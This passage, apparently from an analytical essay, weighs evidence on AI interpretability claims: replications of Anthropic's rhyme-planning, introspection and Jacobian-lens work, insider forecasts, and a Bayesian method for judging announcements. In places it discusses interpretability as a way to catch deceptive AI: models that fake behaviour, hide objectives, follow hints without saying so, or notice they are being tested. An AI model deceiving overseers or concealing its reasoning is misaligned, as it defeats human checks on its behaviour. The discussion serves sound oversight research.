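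Jacopin might have picked the wrong features, so his last test did not rely on features. He took pairs of poems identical except for the last word of the third line, which sets the rhyme for the fourth. He then replaced Gemma's entire internal state at the newline in one poem with the state from the other. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could explain. The test could have detected a switch in as few as 1.4 percent of lines. The original rhyme word was still in the prompt, so Gemma could have recovered the old rhyme from it. But that was also true in Anthropic's experiment, where the newline intervention worked.

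This is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't keep its choice of rhyme at the newline, but weak evidence about Claude. Jacopin calls his result a boundary condition rather than a refutation, since he estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is at least hundreds of times larger. He also chose features that push a model towards a rhyming word, whereas Anthropic worked backwards from a finished line to the features that contributed to it.

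Other outside evidence is mixed. Jacopin reports that Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found rhyme planning in Qwen3 models, and that it grew stronger with model size up to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen co-wrote Anthropic's original paper, so this replication is only partly independent. Maar and colleagues (2026) changed how often models rhyme by adding a direction to their activations. When Jacopin repeated this on Llama 3.2 3B, the share of lines that rhymed fell from 60 to 30 percent, but in Gemma 2 2B the same kind of steering made rhymes more common. A change in how often a model rhymes doesn't show that it chose a particular word in advance.

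### The missing steering strength

Anthropic's paper doesn't report how strongly the team steered or how probable the injected word was before steering, and a replicator needs both numbers. Jacopin had to try eight strengths, and the best one ranged from 1 to 25 across his combinations. An outsider who tries only one strength and sees no effect can't tell whether the model doesn't plan or the intervention was too weak. Readers of Anthropic's paper also can't tell how many strengths the team tried.

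The choice of feature mattered even more. In one Qwen model, injecting one feature raised the word's probability 3.5-fold, while injecting another for the same purpose raised it 33,860-fold. Even after the larger increase, the probability was only 0.009. To judge such a result, readers need the starting and final probabilities and preferably some generated text.

Replicators make mistakes too. In an earlier paper, Jacopin had presented the same kind of spike as a replication of Anthropic's figure, although it was at the last token rather than the newline. That paper's code also read activations from the wrong point in the network, so it showed rhyme features as active at the last token when their correct values were exactly zero. A first version of the new paper concluded that the models improvise. Reviewers objected that he had only failed to find a plan, and he now agrees.

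### Detecting an injected thought

Language models readily describe their own thoughts, but they learned to do this from human writing, so the descriptions alone are weak evidence of introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) addressed this problem by creating an internal state in the model and then asking the model about it. In one example, he built a direction for "all caps" from the difference between a model's activations on text in capital letters and on a control text. He told Claude Opus 4.1 that someone might inject a thought into its activations and asked whether it detected one.

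Without an injection, Claude answered that it didn't notice an injected thought. When Lindsey added the all-caps direction, it answered that it noticed one, apparently related to loudness or shouting. Claude reported the injection before writing anything about shouting, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own reply. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in this way about 20 percent of the time, and Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail.

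The 20 percent rate applies to injections at the right layer and strength, so a new user would probably get a lower one. Choosing a favourable setting does little to weaken the claim that the ability exists, because a model that was only guessing would name the right concept far less than 20 percent of the time. The details Claude added deserve much less trust. For example, it described the all-caps thought as overly intense and unnatural, which Lindsey warns it may have made up.

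Outside researchers have since run versions of the test on open Qwen and Llama models. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and there is evidence that a model can detect an injection even when it cannot identify its content. This suggests that Lindsey's test combines two abilities, detecting that something unusual has happened in the activations and identifying what it was.

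Lindsey counts a model's report as introspection only if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes, and does not come from reading earlier output. The model must also recognize the state internally, beyond having a tendency to produce the matching word. He did not demonstrate that last condition directly, and he allows that the model might recognize only one property of the thought, such as its being unexpected. The outside evidence fits this modest reading better than the everyday meaning of "introspection". An auditor who wants to know what a model is hiding would need the model to identify the content of the thought.

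Prompt sensitivity makes both high and low success rates harder to interpret. A high rate may come from the best of many prompts, and a low rate may mean only that the model was reluctant to do the task. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and that versions trained not to refuse did better. An outside researcher who gets a low rate from Llama can't easily tell whether the model is reluctant to do the task or unable to do it.

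In Anthropic's later paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), Claude named the injected concept in most trials. This result is not directly comparable with the earlier 20 percent, because the team wrote the beginning of Claude's reply, including a claim to have detected a thought, so Claude only had to name the concept. They also used a different kind of direction, obtained with a new tool.

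### What the Jacobian lens measures

The tool is the Jacobian lens, which Neuronpedia also offers for open models. Slightly changing a model's activations at one layer in some direction affects the remaining layers and makes some words a little more likely, either as the next word or later in the text. The lens measures these effects and averages them over many texts. If a direction makes the model more likely to write "spider" on average, the lens associates it with "spider".

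In mathematical terms, the average effect is a table of derivatives called a Jacobian, one for each layer:

J = average of ∂(final-layer activations at this token or a later one) / ∂(activations at this layer)

The lens multiplies the activations h by J, and then converts the result into word scores in the same way the model does at its last layer:

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

W is the model's table for turning final activations into scores for tokens, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand texts. The averaging is essential because in any single text a direction might favour a word for reasons specific to that text. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J and treats every layer as if it were the last.

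The team also used the lens to change activations. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the web-spinning animal has, swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. They tested such swaps on 50 two-step questions, choosing replacements at random from the same category. The model gave the answer that matched the replacement 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

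Some swaps changed only part of Claude's behaviour. The team gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as that language's word for "hello". But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. Claude apparently uses the information in these directions to answer questions and reason, but gets that information from elsewhere for more routine processing.

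This resembles global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes run separately in the human brain, and that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a space that all of them can use. Gurnee and colleagues claim that a small set of "verbalizable" directions in Claude has a similar function, although it accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in activations at any layer. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

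They also report many failures. In a broader test, which required one concept to work in several questions, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. The lens can only identify concepts that have a single token, and some of its word lists make no sense to a reader. When a company reports this much detail, its examples deserve a smaller discount.

### Nanda's test on Qwen, item by item

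Nanda's review is one of three that Anthropic invited for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He and two researchers he mentors, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. They built their lens from only 25 short texts because Anthropic's tests had shown that ten work almost as well as a thousand.

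| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Comparing the lens across layers | Similar bands, but less clean |
| Concepts in different languages | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Typos | Replicated |
| Associated concepts | Low scores, which Nanda still counts as a success |
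| Facts that take two steps | Swaps worked, but a simpler explanation fits |
| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda counted the association test as a success because his dataset accepted only one answer per question, and relevant words ranked well above others in the examples he inspected. He may be right, but he made this judgement after seeing the scores. The test of holding a concept in mind also reproduced one of Lindsey's less dramatic results in another company's model. Lindsey had found that every model he tested represented a word such as "aquariums" more strongly when told to think about it while writing an unrelated sentence.

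The most instructive case is two-step facts, such as the capital of the country that makes champagne. A model might first work out "France" and then use that to find "Paris". But the directions for "France" and "Paris" might also overlap, because both contain something like a general Frenchness. Replacing the "France" direction with another country's would then partly change the answer too, and the experiment would appear to show a reasoning step that never took place.

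Gurnee and colleagues tested for two-step reasoning in Claude by swapping either the intermediate concept or the final answer. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent of the model's depth earlier, as expected if Claude works out the country before the capital. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could handle were too easy, with too many pairs like France and Paris. His data therefore neither refute two-step reasoning in Qwen nor replicate the Claude finding.

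Nanda could not explain the failures in poetry and arithmetic, and suggests that his team may have made an error or that Qwen is less capable. In Anthropic's poetry example, which used Claude, swapping "fight" for "light" after the line "The soldier marched into the night" changed the end of the next line from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. Limited ability is a slightly weak explanation for the poetry failure in Qwen, because Hanna and Ameisen found rhyme planning in Qwen3 models half the size. The problem may be how the lens represents planned words in Qwen, or the test itself.

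Nanda calls the paper fantastic and writes that his team "replicated the core claims", but the results he lists support a narrower conclusion. The team reproduced two findings: the lens finds relevant concepts in another model, Qwen, and changing those concepts has some effect. It could not cleanly reproduce the experiments on two-step facts, poetry and arithmetic. In his review, Nanda singled out these three when he wrote that the experiments on multi-step reasoning were more persuasive than the examples of what the lens reads out. The replication supports the method, but whether Qwen uses these directions to reason in several steps remains open.

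He is more cautious about how useful the lens is. He expects it to help auditors form hypotheses about strange behaviour, but also to miss important things and produce many false alarms. A reader of his review then ran a small test on Qwen2.5 7B, using the lens to detect when the model had followed a hint without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 and a method that only counted words scored 0.690. The difference was too small to meet the standard the reader had set before running the test.

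The replication also produced a new finding. Qwen's vocabulary contains Chinese tokens that express whole phrases, and the lens often showed tokens for "what does this mean" on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. When the team steered against these tokens, Qwen was more likely to miss a pun. The team chose the prompts by hand and calls the result preliminary. Still, an invalid method would be less likely to produce a sensible result that its inventors hadn't thought of.

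### A failure on GPT-2 and the missing blocks

A self-described beginner got a much worse result from two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. They compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the older logit lens ranked the word that the model was about to predict. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 layers of the larger one. Fitting the Jacobian lens on more text didn't help.

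This is a weak challenge to Anthropic's claim, because the Jacobian lens is meant to find concepts that a model is using on the way to an answer, and these are often not the next word. In Claude, too, the lens rarely predicts the next word until the last few layers. The second part of the test is harder to dismiss. It measured predictions one to five words further ahead, where the Jacobian lens should have an advantage, and the logit lens did better again. But GPT-2 is very old and small, and the logit lens works unusually well on it.

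One version of the experiment could easily have been mistaken for a successful replication. When the tester kept only the largest 1 percent of the numbers in J, the Jacobian lens won at 7 of 11 layers. But its output was mostly commas and other common filler, which is so frequent that a lens can get a good score by always naming it.

Erik Hoel, who also complained about research by press release, made a more serious objection. Gurnee and colleagues divide Claude's layers into three groups. In roughly the first third, the lens finds almost nothing. A long middle section holds the workspace, and the last few layers mostly represent the next word. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, these groups appear as three distinct blocks on a plot of how similar the lens is between layers. Hoel points to a similar analysis of many open models, by someone at the AI company Prime Intellect, in which the blocks are missing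 or there are too many.

Hoel thinks this matters because the blocks are among the few results that the method doesn't guarantee. The lens picks out directions linked to what a model is likely to write, so we should expect them to affect what the model reports. The method doesn't force the middle layers to form a block, so the absence of one could be evidence against a workspace. Hoel concedes that the analysis is early, is not his own and is not an exact replication.

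Nanda also saw four or five overlapping bands in Qwen, and Gurnee and colleagues wrote that the transitions are more gradual in some models and that measuring only some layers makes them look sharper than they are. Readers should therefore discount the tidy three-part picture as a general description of language models.

The workspace claim doesn't depend entirely on that picture. The Spanish-to-French swaps would be just as interesting if the layers changed gradually. In another experiment, whose main measurement didn't use the lens, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a blend of two country names. Activations in early layers tracked the proportions of the blend, but from about 38 percent of the way through the model they settled on one country or the other. Hoel responds to this kind of result by arguing that the model has merely committed to an interpretation, which it has to do at some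 point. The experiment supports the idea that something changes at that depth, but the change need not mean that what follows is a global workspace.

### What an invited review is worth

Nanda works for a competitor, so he has no obvious commercial reason to praise Anthropic's research. He wants to use the lens on Google's Gemini, which gives him a good practical reason to find out whether the research is right. He also published his failures. All this makes his replication more credible than one by Anthropic's own staff.

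On the other hand, Anthropic chose him, and authors can usually guess who will be interested in their work. Nanda writes that he already suspected models had something like a working memory and so didn't need much evidence to be convinced. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who wrote another of the reviews, have a more direct stake. They helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired the paper, and finding such a workspace in Claude makes their theory look more important. They call the finding a landmark in consciousness research.

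The advance draft gave Nanda time to run experiments. Without it, readers would have seen Anthropic's claims for weeks before any outside test. It also let the reviewers improve the paper. Dehaene and Naccache asked whether concepts enter the workspace in an all-or-nothing way, as their theory says they do in the human brain. Anthropic's results on this, from blends like the one described above, came after the first draft of their review, which marks the later results so that readers can see what the exchange produced. But reviewers who have helped shape a paper over several weeks may find it harder to judge it as outsiders would.

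An invitation probably affects a reviewer's overall verdict more than it affects the individual results. A less sympathetic researcher might not have called the paper fantastic, but would probably still have found that the poetry test failed. Readers can therefore rely more on Nanda's individual results than on his summary of them.

### The claims that outsiders can test

Researchers can test the global workspace finding on open models better than the other two findings, because its paper's title refers to language models in general. If many open models lack the three-part structure, the general claim is wrong on that point, and Anthropic can't object that outsiders used the wrong model. The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a particular rhyme concerns one instance in one model. Failures to replicate it on models a fraction of Haiku's size hardly count against it, according to the earlier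 calculation for substitute models.

The introspection finding is an intermediate case. Lindsey's claim concerns particular Claude models, but the outside tests suggest a different explanation of the same behaviour, in which a model detects a disturbance without knowing what it is. Researchers can check whether Claude's answers fit that explanation. A replication that offers a rival explanation is more useful for judging a proprietary model than one that only reports whether an effect appeared. Nanda's point about France and Paris is similar, and Anthropic had already run the comparison in Claude that addresses it.

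The claim about the Jacobian lens as a method has the best outside support so far. Another team used a draft of the paper to build a lens for another company's model, and got sensible results for several kinds of concept. No comparable outside group has run Anthropic's full original procedure for finding planned rhymes on a large model.

Replications are also published selectively. In the earlier example, where true claims replicate half the time and false ones 10 percent of the time, one success multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 5. But if ten groups try and the public hears only of successes, a true claim will almost certainly produce at least one, and a false claim has a 65 percent chance of doing so. News of a successful replication then multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. If the public hears only of failures, a reported failure is almost no evidence against the claim, because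 ten attempts would nearly always include one whether the claim is true or false.

Both kinds of selection are plausible. A failure to reproduce a famous company's result attracts readers, while a student whose test fails may assume a bug and give up. Nanda's failed poetry and arithmetic tests were reported in two lines of a longer review, and might otherwise have gone unpublished.

### Making checks routine

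A group could avoid much of this selection by choosing findings in advance and publishing every outcome. Jacopin took some of these steps. He wrote his paper for a publication track on reproducibility, set the criteria for his main experiments before running them, and released his code and results. One of the track's reviewers pointed out that an injection at the last token has a direct route to the next word, and Jacopin added the comparison with random features in response.

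Some researchers want to make such checks routine. In June 2026, some called for auditable interpretability, and Second Look Research is an organised replication effort. These efforts still depend on companies reporting enough detail. Jacopin had no reported steering strength to copy, and Nanda's team had to write its own questions for several tests, which may explain some of the differences from Anthropic's results.

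AI agents could make replication much less work. Nanda reports that a coding agent with access to the paper reproduced the Jacobian lens fairly well. His team also built a version for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors, although they did not check it carefully. He recommends that researchers read some of the results themselves, especially when an agent has worked on its own, because agents can get the details of an evaluation wrong.

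Good controls catch some of these errors automatically. In Jacopin's last experiment, replacing activations with identical ones should have had no effect. It did have an effect in an early version of his code, which exposed a bug. An agent could run checks like this on every replication.

A failed replication is harder to diagnose, because it could come from a bug, a weaker model or a false claim. Nanda's team couldn't tell which of these explained its failures to replicate the poetry and arithmetic findings. Anthropic could help by running the team's code on Claude, with questions of suitable difficulty. If the code found planned rhymes in Claude, the failed poetry replication would probably be due to Qwen. If it didn't, the problem would more likely be the test or Anthropic's original finding.

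## Insider forecasts and how much to discount them

When someone at an AI company predicts that interpretability will succeed, outsiders can't check the prediction as they could an experiment, by rerunning it on another model. Until the forecast date arrives, they have to weigh what that person knows and wants. After that, they can score the forecast only if the forecaster had clearly defined success.

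### Amodei's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Developers would give a model a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power, or a vulnerability to jailbreaks. They would then try to fix the problems and scan the model again.

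The 2027 date was a goal, and Amodei's forecast was more cautious. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He was in a hurry because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

He estimated that most of the work was still to be done. He believed even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million live features, which would cover roughly 1 percent of a billion concepts if each feature matched one concept.

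In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a more modest target. By 1 October, its alignment assessments (checks on how a model tends to behave) were to include interpretability work that added "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". According to its *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic had moderate confidence in the interpretability parts of this goal and high confidence in the rest. Some of the doubt was about timing, since interpretability work on a new model might not be finished by the model's release date.

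Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, reporting that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards included evidence from it. This shows that staff use the tools, but the goal was to learn something that behavioural tests miss, and Anthropic's update doesn't report whether that happened. On the same page, Anthropic scored a different goal much more precisely. It had compared an automated system for finding jailbreaks with human bounty hunters on 24 combinations of question and safeguard, and the system matched or beat the best human entry on all of them. A similar score for interpretability would count the problems that auditors found only with its help.

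Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) listed no dated interpretability goal after that update, although the company redacts the public version. In December, Lindsey was still writing that it was urgent to improve and evaluate methods for monitoring a model's activations.

On the public evidence, Anthropic doesn't look close to the 2027 goal, but nobody can score it yet. "By 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year, and Amodei didn't define "reliably" or "most". If "most" means just over half, an AI agent has already met that threshold for finding planted behaviours in Anthropic researchers' auditing games, although the most useful tools it had didn't read activations.

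### Nanda's lower expectations

Nanda predicted in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025) that neither interpretability nor tests of outward behaviour would provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. By "highly reliable" he meant perhaps a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe.

Nanda was answering a popular argument, which he had once accepted, that researchers have to look inside AI systems because a deceptive one could fake its behaviour much more easily than its internal processing. He objected that looking inside has equally serious problems. The tools make errors, and researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it. When a reader mentioned a deception probe with a reported accuracy of 95 to 99 percent, Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99 percent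 confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations.

He hedged the prediction heavily, calling forecasting research progress "a highly questionable endeavour" and saying he couldn't reason well about what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve. He still thought interpretability could add a lot of value as one safeguard among several, especially for AI systems short of superintelligence.

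Nanda took the same position in an interview that year. His interviewer, Wiblin, summarised it as a warning that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Nanda calls himself a "big convert to probes" and describes them as simple, boring and effective. He didn't want listeners to conclude that the field should shrink. In a passage quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says interpretability can't guarantee that an AI isn't deceptive, but he doesn't think anything else can either.

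Part of the apparent disagreement between Nanda and Amodei comes from their different standards. A tool that caught 90 percent of model problems would meet Amodei's goal on most readings, but missing one problem in ten would be far too many for Nanda. Nanda also corrected his own post after rereading Amodei's essay, because he had overstated Amodei's claim. They still differ on the outlook, since Amodei felt that the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way", while Nanda expected useful but unreliable tools.

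Nanda's team at Google DeepMind changed its methods to match these expectations. Smith and colleagues recommend testing each idea on a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for the real goal. They often give an idea about two weeks to show promise, and they write that it is "easy to fool ourselves". The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them mainly by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. It later thought it would have progressed much faster with proxy tasks.

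The team also reported one of its own failed forecasts. It said that, while working on SAEs, it would "certainly have predicted" that they would make it easier to steer a model against an abstract concept such as test awareness. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the SAE features did no better than simpler directions. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the same case to argue for simple methods and measurable goals.

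### What insiders know, and what they want

Insiders have better evidence than outsiders. Smith and colleagues say their advantages include access to frontier models, the models' training data and a lot of computing power. Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with every full-time employee. Staff also learn months before the public which experiments are working, and they know about failures that nobody wrote up. An honest insider's forecast may therefore be the only public evidence of a company's unpublished results.

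But in the spring of 2025 Amodei and Nanda both had this kind of access and reached quite different conclusions. Perhaps their companies had seen different results, or perhaps the private evidence wasn't decisive. An outsider who wants to defer to insiders still has to choose between them. Insiders also change their minds in both directions. According to Hyperdimensional, Cammarata once left interpretability research pessimistic about its future, then announced in October 2026 that it might be far more tractable than people had assumed.

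People also tend to choose work they believe in. Suppose 1,000 researchers are evenly split on whether interpretability will succeed, and 30 percent of the optimists but only 5 percent of the pessimists join the field. The field then has 150 optimists and 25 pessimists, so a survey of its members would find 86 percent of them optimistic even if everybody answered honestly. A survey of interpretability researchers should therefore be compared with one of people who considered the field and chose something else.

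A forecast can also be used to recruit. In his essay, Amodei mentions open positions on Anthropic's interpretability team, encourages neuroscientists to switch fields and tells competitors to invest more. He also supports export controls on chips, arguing that a lead of one or two years could give interpretability time to mature. A forecast that success is near but not assured helps him make all of these appeals. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, and if it attracts enough good researchers, it could help bring about the success it predicts.

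Nanda had an incentive to be pessimistic, because his team had already given SAE research a lower priority in March 2025 and his forecast in May supported that decision. In their later post, Smith and colleagues denied that they were trying to prove their usefulness to Google, and said they had a lot of autonomy. But Nanda also had something to lose by lowering expectations for interpretability, because he had spent years promoting it.

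Suppose a reader thinks interpretability has a 20 percent chance of success. Suppose also that the head of a company with a large interpretability team would publish an optimistic forecast 90 percent of the time if the field is going to succeed, and 70 percent of the time if it isn't. By the odds formula, an optimistic forecast should raise the reader's confidence only to 24 percent, while any other response should lower it to 8 percent. These figures are invented, but a forecast should generally move readers more when the forecaster had reasons to say the opposite.

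A good track record would help an insider overcome these doubts, but building one requires forecasts that someone can score. Casper gave a probability for each of his ten predictions about a single paper, and anyone could check them once it came out. Amodei gave no probability for 2027 and no test, and Nanda gave a rough threshold without a date. Anthropic expressed "moderate confidence" and gave a date, but its final update didn't answer the question posed in its goal.

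### Five methods that faded

Readers who don't trust forecasts can look at the field's past. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that interpretability keeps producing results that cause excitement and then fade, and they give five examples.

| Example | Why it seemed promising | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation (from 2015) | Images suggested what single neurons in a vision model respond to | Neurons often responded to unrelated things, and images that nobody had hand-picked were hard to read |
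| Saliency maps | They highlighted the parts of an image that seemed to matter to a model's decision | A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers |
| A neuron in the language model BERT | The sentences that activated it most had a clear pattern | The pattern vanished on a different dataset (2021) |
| A circuit in DeepMind's Chinchilla model | Researchers found components involved in a task in a large model | It took months, and the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly (2023) |
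| Sparse autoencoders | They seemed to split activations into readable concepts | They lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests |

They conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that planners should assume mechanistic interpretability won't work out.

The failures are real, but the examples are mixed. Hendrycks and Hiscott define mechanistic interpretability as the search for the neurons and circuits responsible for a task. Saliency maps highlight parts of the input, so they don't fit that definition. The BERT example is a warning researchers published about a way of reading neurons, and the Chinchilla example is a single study. SAEs failed as classifiers but have been useful for finding flaws in datasets.

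The critics also chose their examples after they knew how each had turned out. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons, and he and Hiscott recommend it as the better approach. Their examples don't include it, although it also reads and changes a model's activations. In his favour, Hendrycks was sceptical long before SAEs lost to probes. In a comment on the DeepMind team's December post, he says he left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems because of that scepticism.

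Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the size of frontier models makes more failures likely. A frontier model's parameters take up terabytes, and nobody is likely to compress its behaviour into a paragraph without losing the rare cases in which it does something dangerous. This is a strong argument against complete understanding but a weaker one against Amodei's brain scan, which would only need to detect problems. Still, a scan that missed the rare cases would miss some of the most important problems.

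### Potts's defence

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University (2025) gives four cases in which interpretability led to improvements. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier by using a new method for explaining a classifier's decisions. Later, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a model that continue repeated patterns, helped researchers improve an alternative type of language model. Research on causal abstraction improved steering, and the discovery of "register tokens" improved vision models. Potts adds that such a list could be very long.

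Potts also chose his examples after the fact. He points out that people once dismissed number theory and neural networks, which turned out to be enormously important. These examples are a good reason not to write off a field early, but they can't show how often a dismissed field recovers, because such lists leave out the dismissed fields that never amounted to anything. He also defines interpretability broadly enough to include informal studies of how networks behave, and by that definition the field could hardly fail.

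Potts concedes much more about safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it without any publicly known help from interpretability. Potts wrote that he still had no success story to point to. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial behavioural testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment. He wrote this for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic, whose guests probably hoped for something more encouraging, so his concession needs little discounting.

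A month later, Anthropic published a candidate for the missing success story. Smith and colleagues describe the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a case where an alignment test broke and interpretability researchers fixed it. This is a better example than Potts had in August 2025, but outsiders still can't repeat the work.

The choice of examples can determine the base rate, meaning the share of comparable methods that have succeeded. A common way to estimate a rate from a few cases is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Hendrycks and Hiscott's five cases include no successes, so the estimate is 1/7, or 14 percent. Adding Potts's four successes raises it to 5/11, or 45 percent. Neither number is a real estimate of the field's success rate, because both sides picked cases that supported their argument.

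Someone could make a fairer estimate by taking every interpretability method presented at a major conference in, say, 2019 and following each for five years. A reader judging an exciting new announcement should compare it with earlier methods that also caused excitement when they were new, and Hendrycks and Hiscott's list is a reasonable start. The list is a poor guide to the whole field, though, because it leaves out methods that worked without causing much excitement, such as Nanda's boring probes.

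### A procedure for reading an announcement

Suppose a company announces a tool that reads a model's activations and names any objective the model is hiding. The company shows one model on which the tool succeeded, but doesn't say how many models it tried or whether simply questioning the model would have worked as well. The numbers below are illustrative.

1. **Start from a base rate.** Before looking at the details, the reader gives such tools a 20 percent chance of working, and thinks that half of those that work do better than questioning. A tool that works names the objective in half of its attempts, and one that doesn't gets there by luck in one attempt out of 20.
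2. **Name the kind of claim.** The single success supports an existence claim about one model, and that needs little discount. The reader wants to know whether the tool works in general (a method claim) and whether it beats questioning (a usefulness claim).
3. **Ask how the company chose its cases.** It doesn't say, so the reader assumes that it showed its best result.
4. **Ask how many attempts it made.** The reader gives a 20 percent chance to one attempt, 40 percent to five and 40 percent to 20. The company would then have a success to show with probability 0.89 if the tool works and 0.36 if it doesn't, so the demonstration multiplies the odds that it works by about 2.5.
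5. **Ask whether it ran a baseline.** The reader thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the company compared the tool with questioning and would have published a win but not a loss. If the tool is better, the company would have stayed silent only 40 percent of the time. If it isn't, silence was certain.
6. **Ask whether outsiders repeated it.** An outside group has promised to try the method on an open-weight model and publish the result either way. The reader expects it to succeed half the time if the tool works and 10 percent of the time if it doesn't.

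The reader updates after each piece of evidence:

| Evidence so far | Doesn't work | Works, but no better than questioning | Works better than questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Demonstration | 62% | 19% | 19% |
| No word on a baseline | 70% | 22% | 9% |
| Outside test succeeds | 31% | 49% | 20% |
| Outside test fails instead | 81% | 14% | 6% |

After a successful outside test, the reader is 69 percent confident that the tool works but only 20 percent confident that it beats questioning. The outside group didn't test the second claim, so more replications of the same kind wouldn't settle it. A fair comparison with questioning would help much more.

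The base rate matters a lot. After the demonstration alone, a reader who started from Hendrycks and Hiscott's 14 percent would be at 29 percent, while one who started from 45 percent would be at 67 percent. Readers who disagree about an announcement may therefore be disagreeing about the field's past, which is worth checking before they argue about the new result.

### Counting the incentive once

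This calculation already accounts for the company's interest in good news. Without that interest, the reader might have assigned a 40 percent chance to one attempt, 40 percent to five attempts and 20 percent to 20 attempts, and the demonstration would have multiplied the odds by 3.3. The multiplier fell to 2.5 because the reader suspected that the company had searched harder for a success.

Suppose the reader halves the multiplier of 2.5 because the company profits from good news, then halves it again because the company picked the example. The multiplier falls to 0.62, and the reader's confidence that the tool works drops from 20 to 13 percent. The reader is now treating an impressive demonstration as evidence against the tool, which selection alone can't justify. The reader has counted both worries twice, because the estimate of how many attempts the company made already covered them.

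The incentive affects the calculation in one other place, step 5, where the reader assumed that the company would hide a loss to the baseline. This isn't double counting, because the unpublished comparison is a different experiment from the unpublished attempts. If the company later shows that it made only one attempt, the reader should raise the demonstration's multiplier to 10 and keep the discount for the missing baseline.
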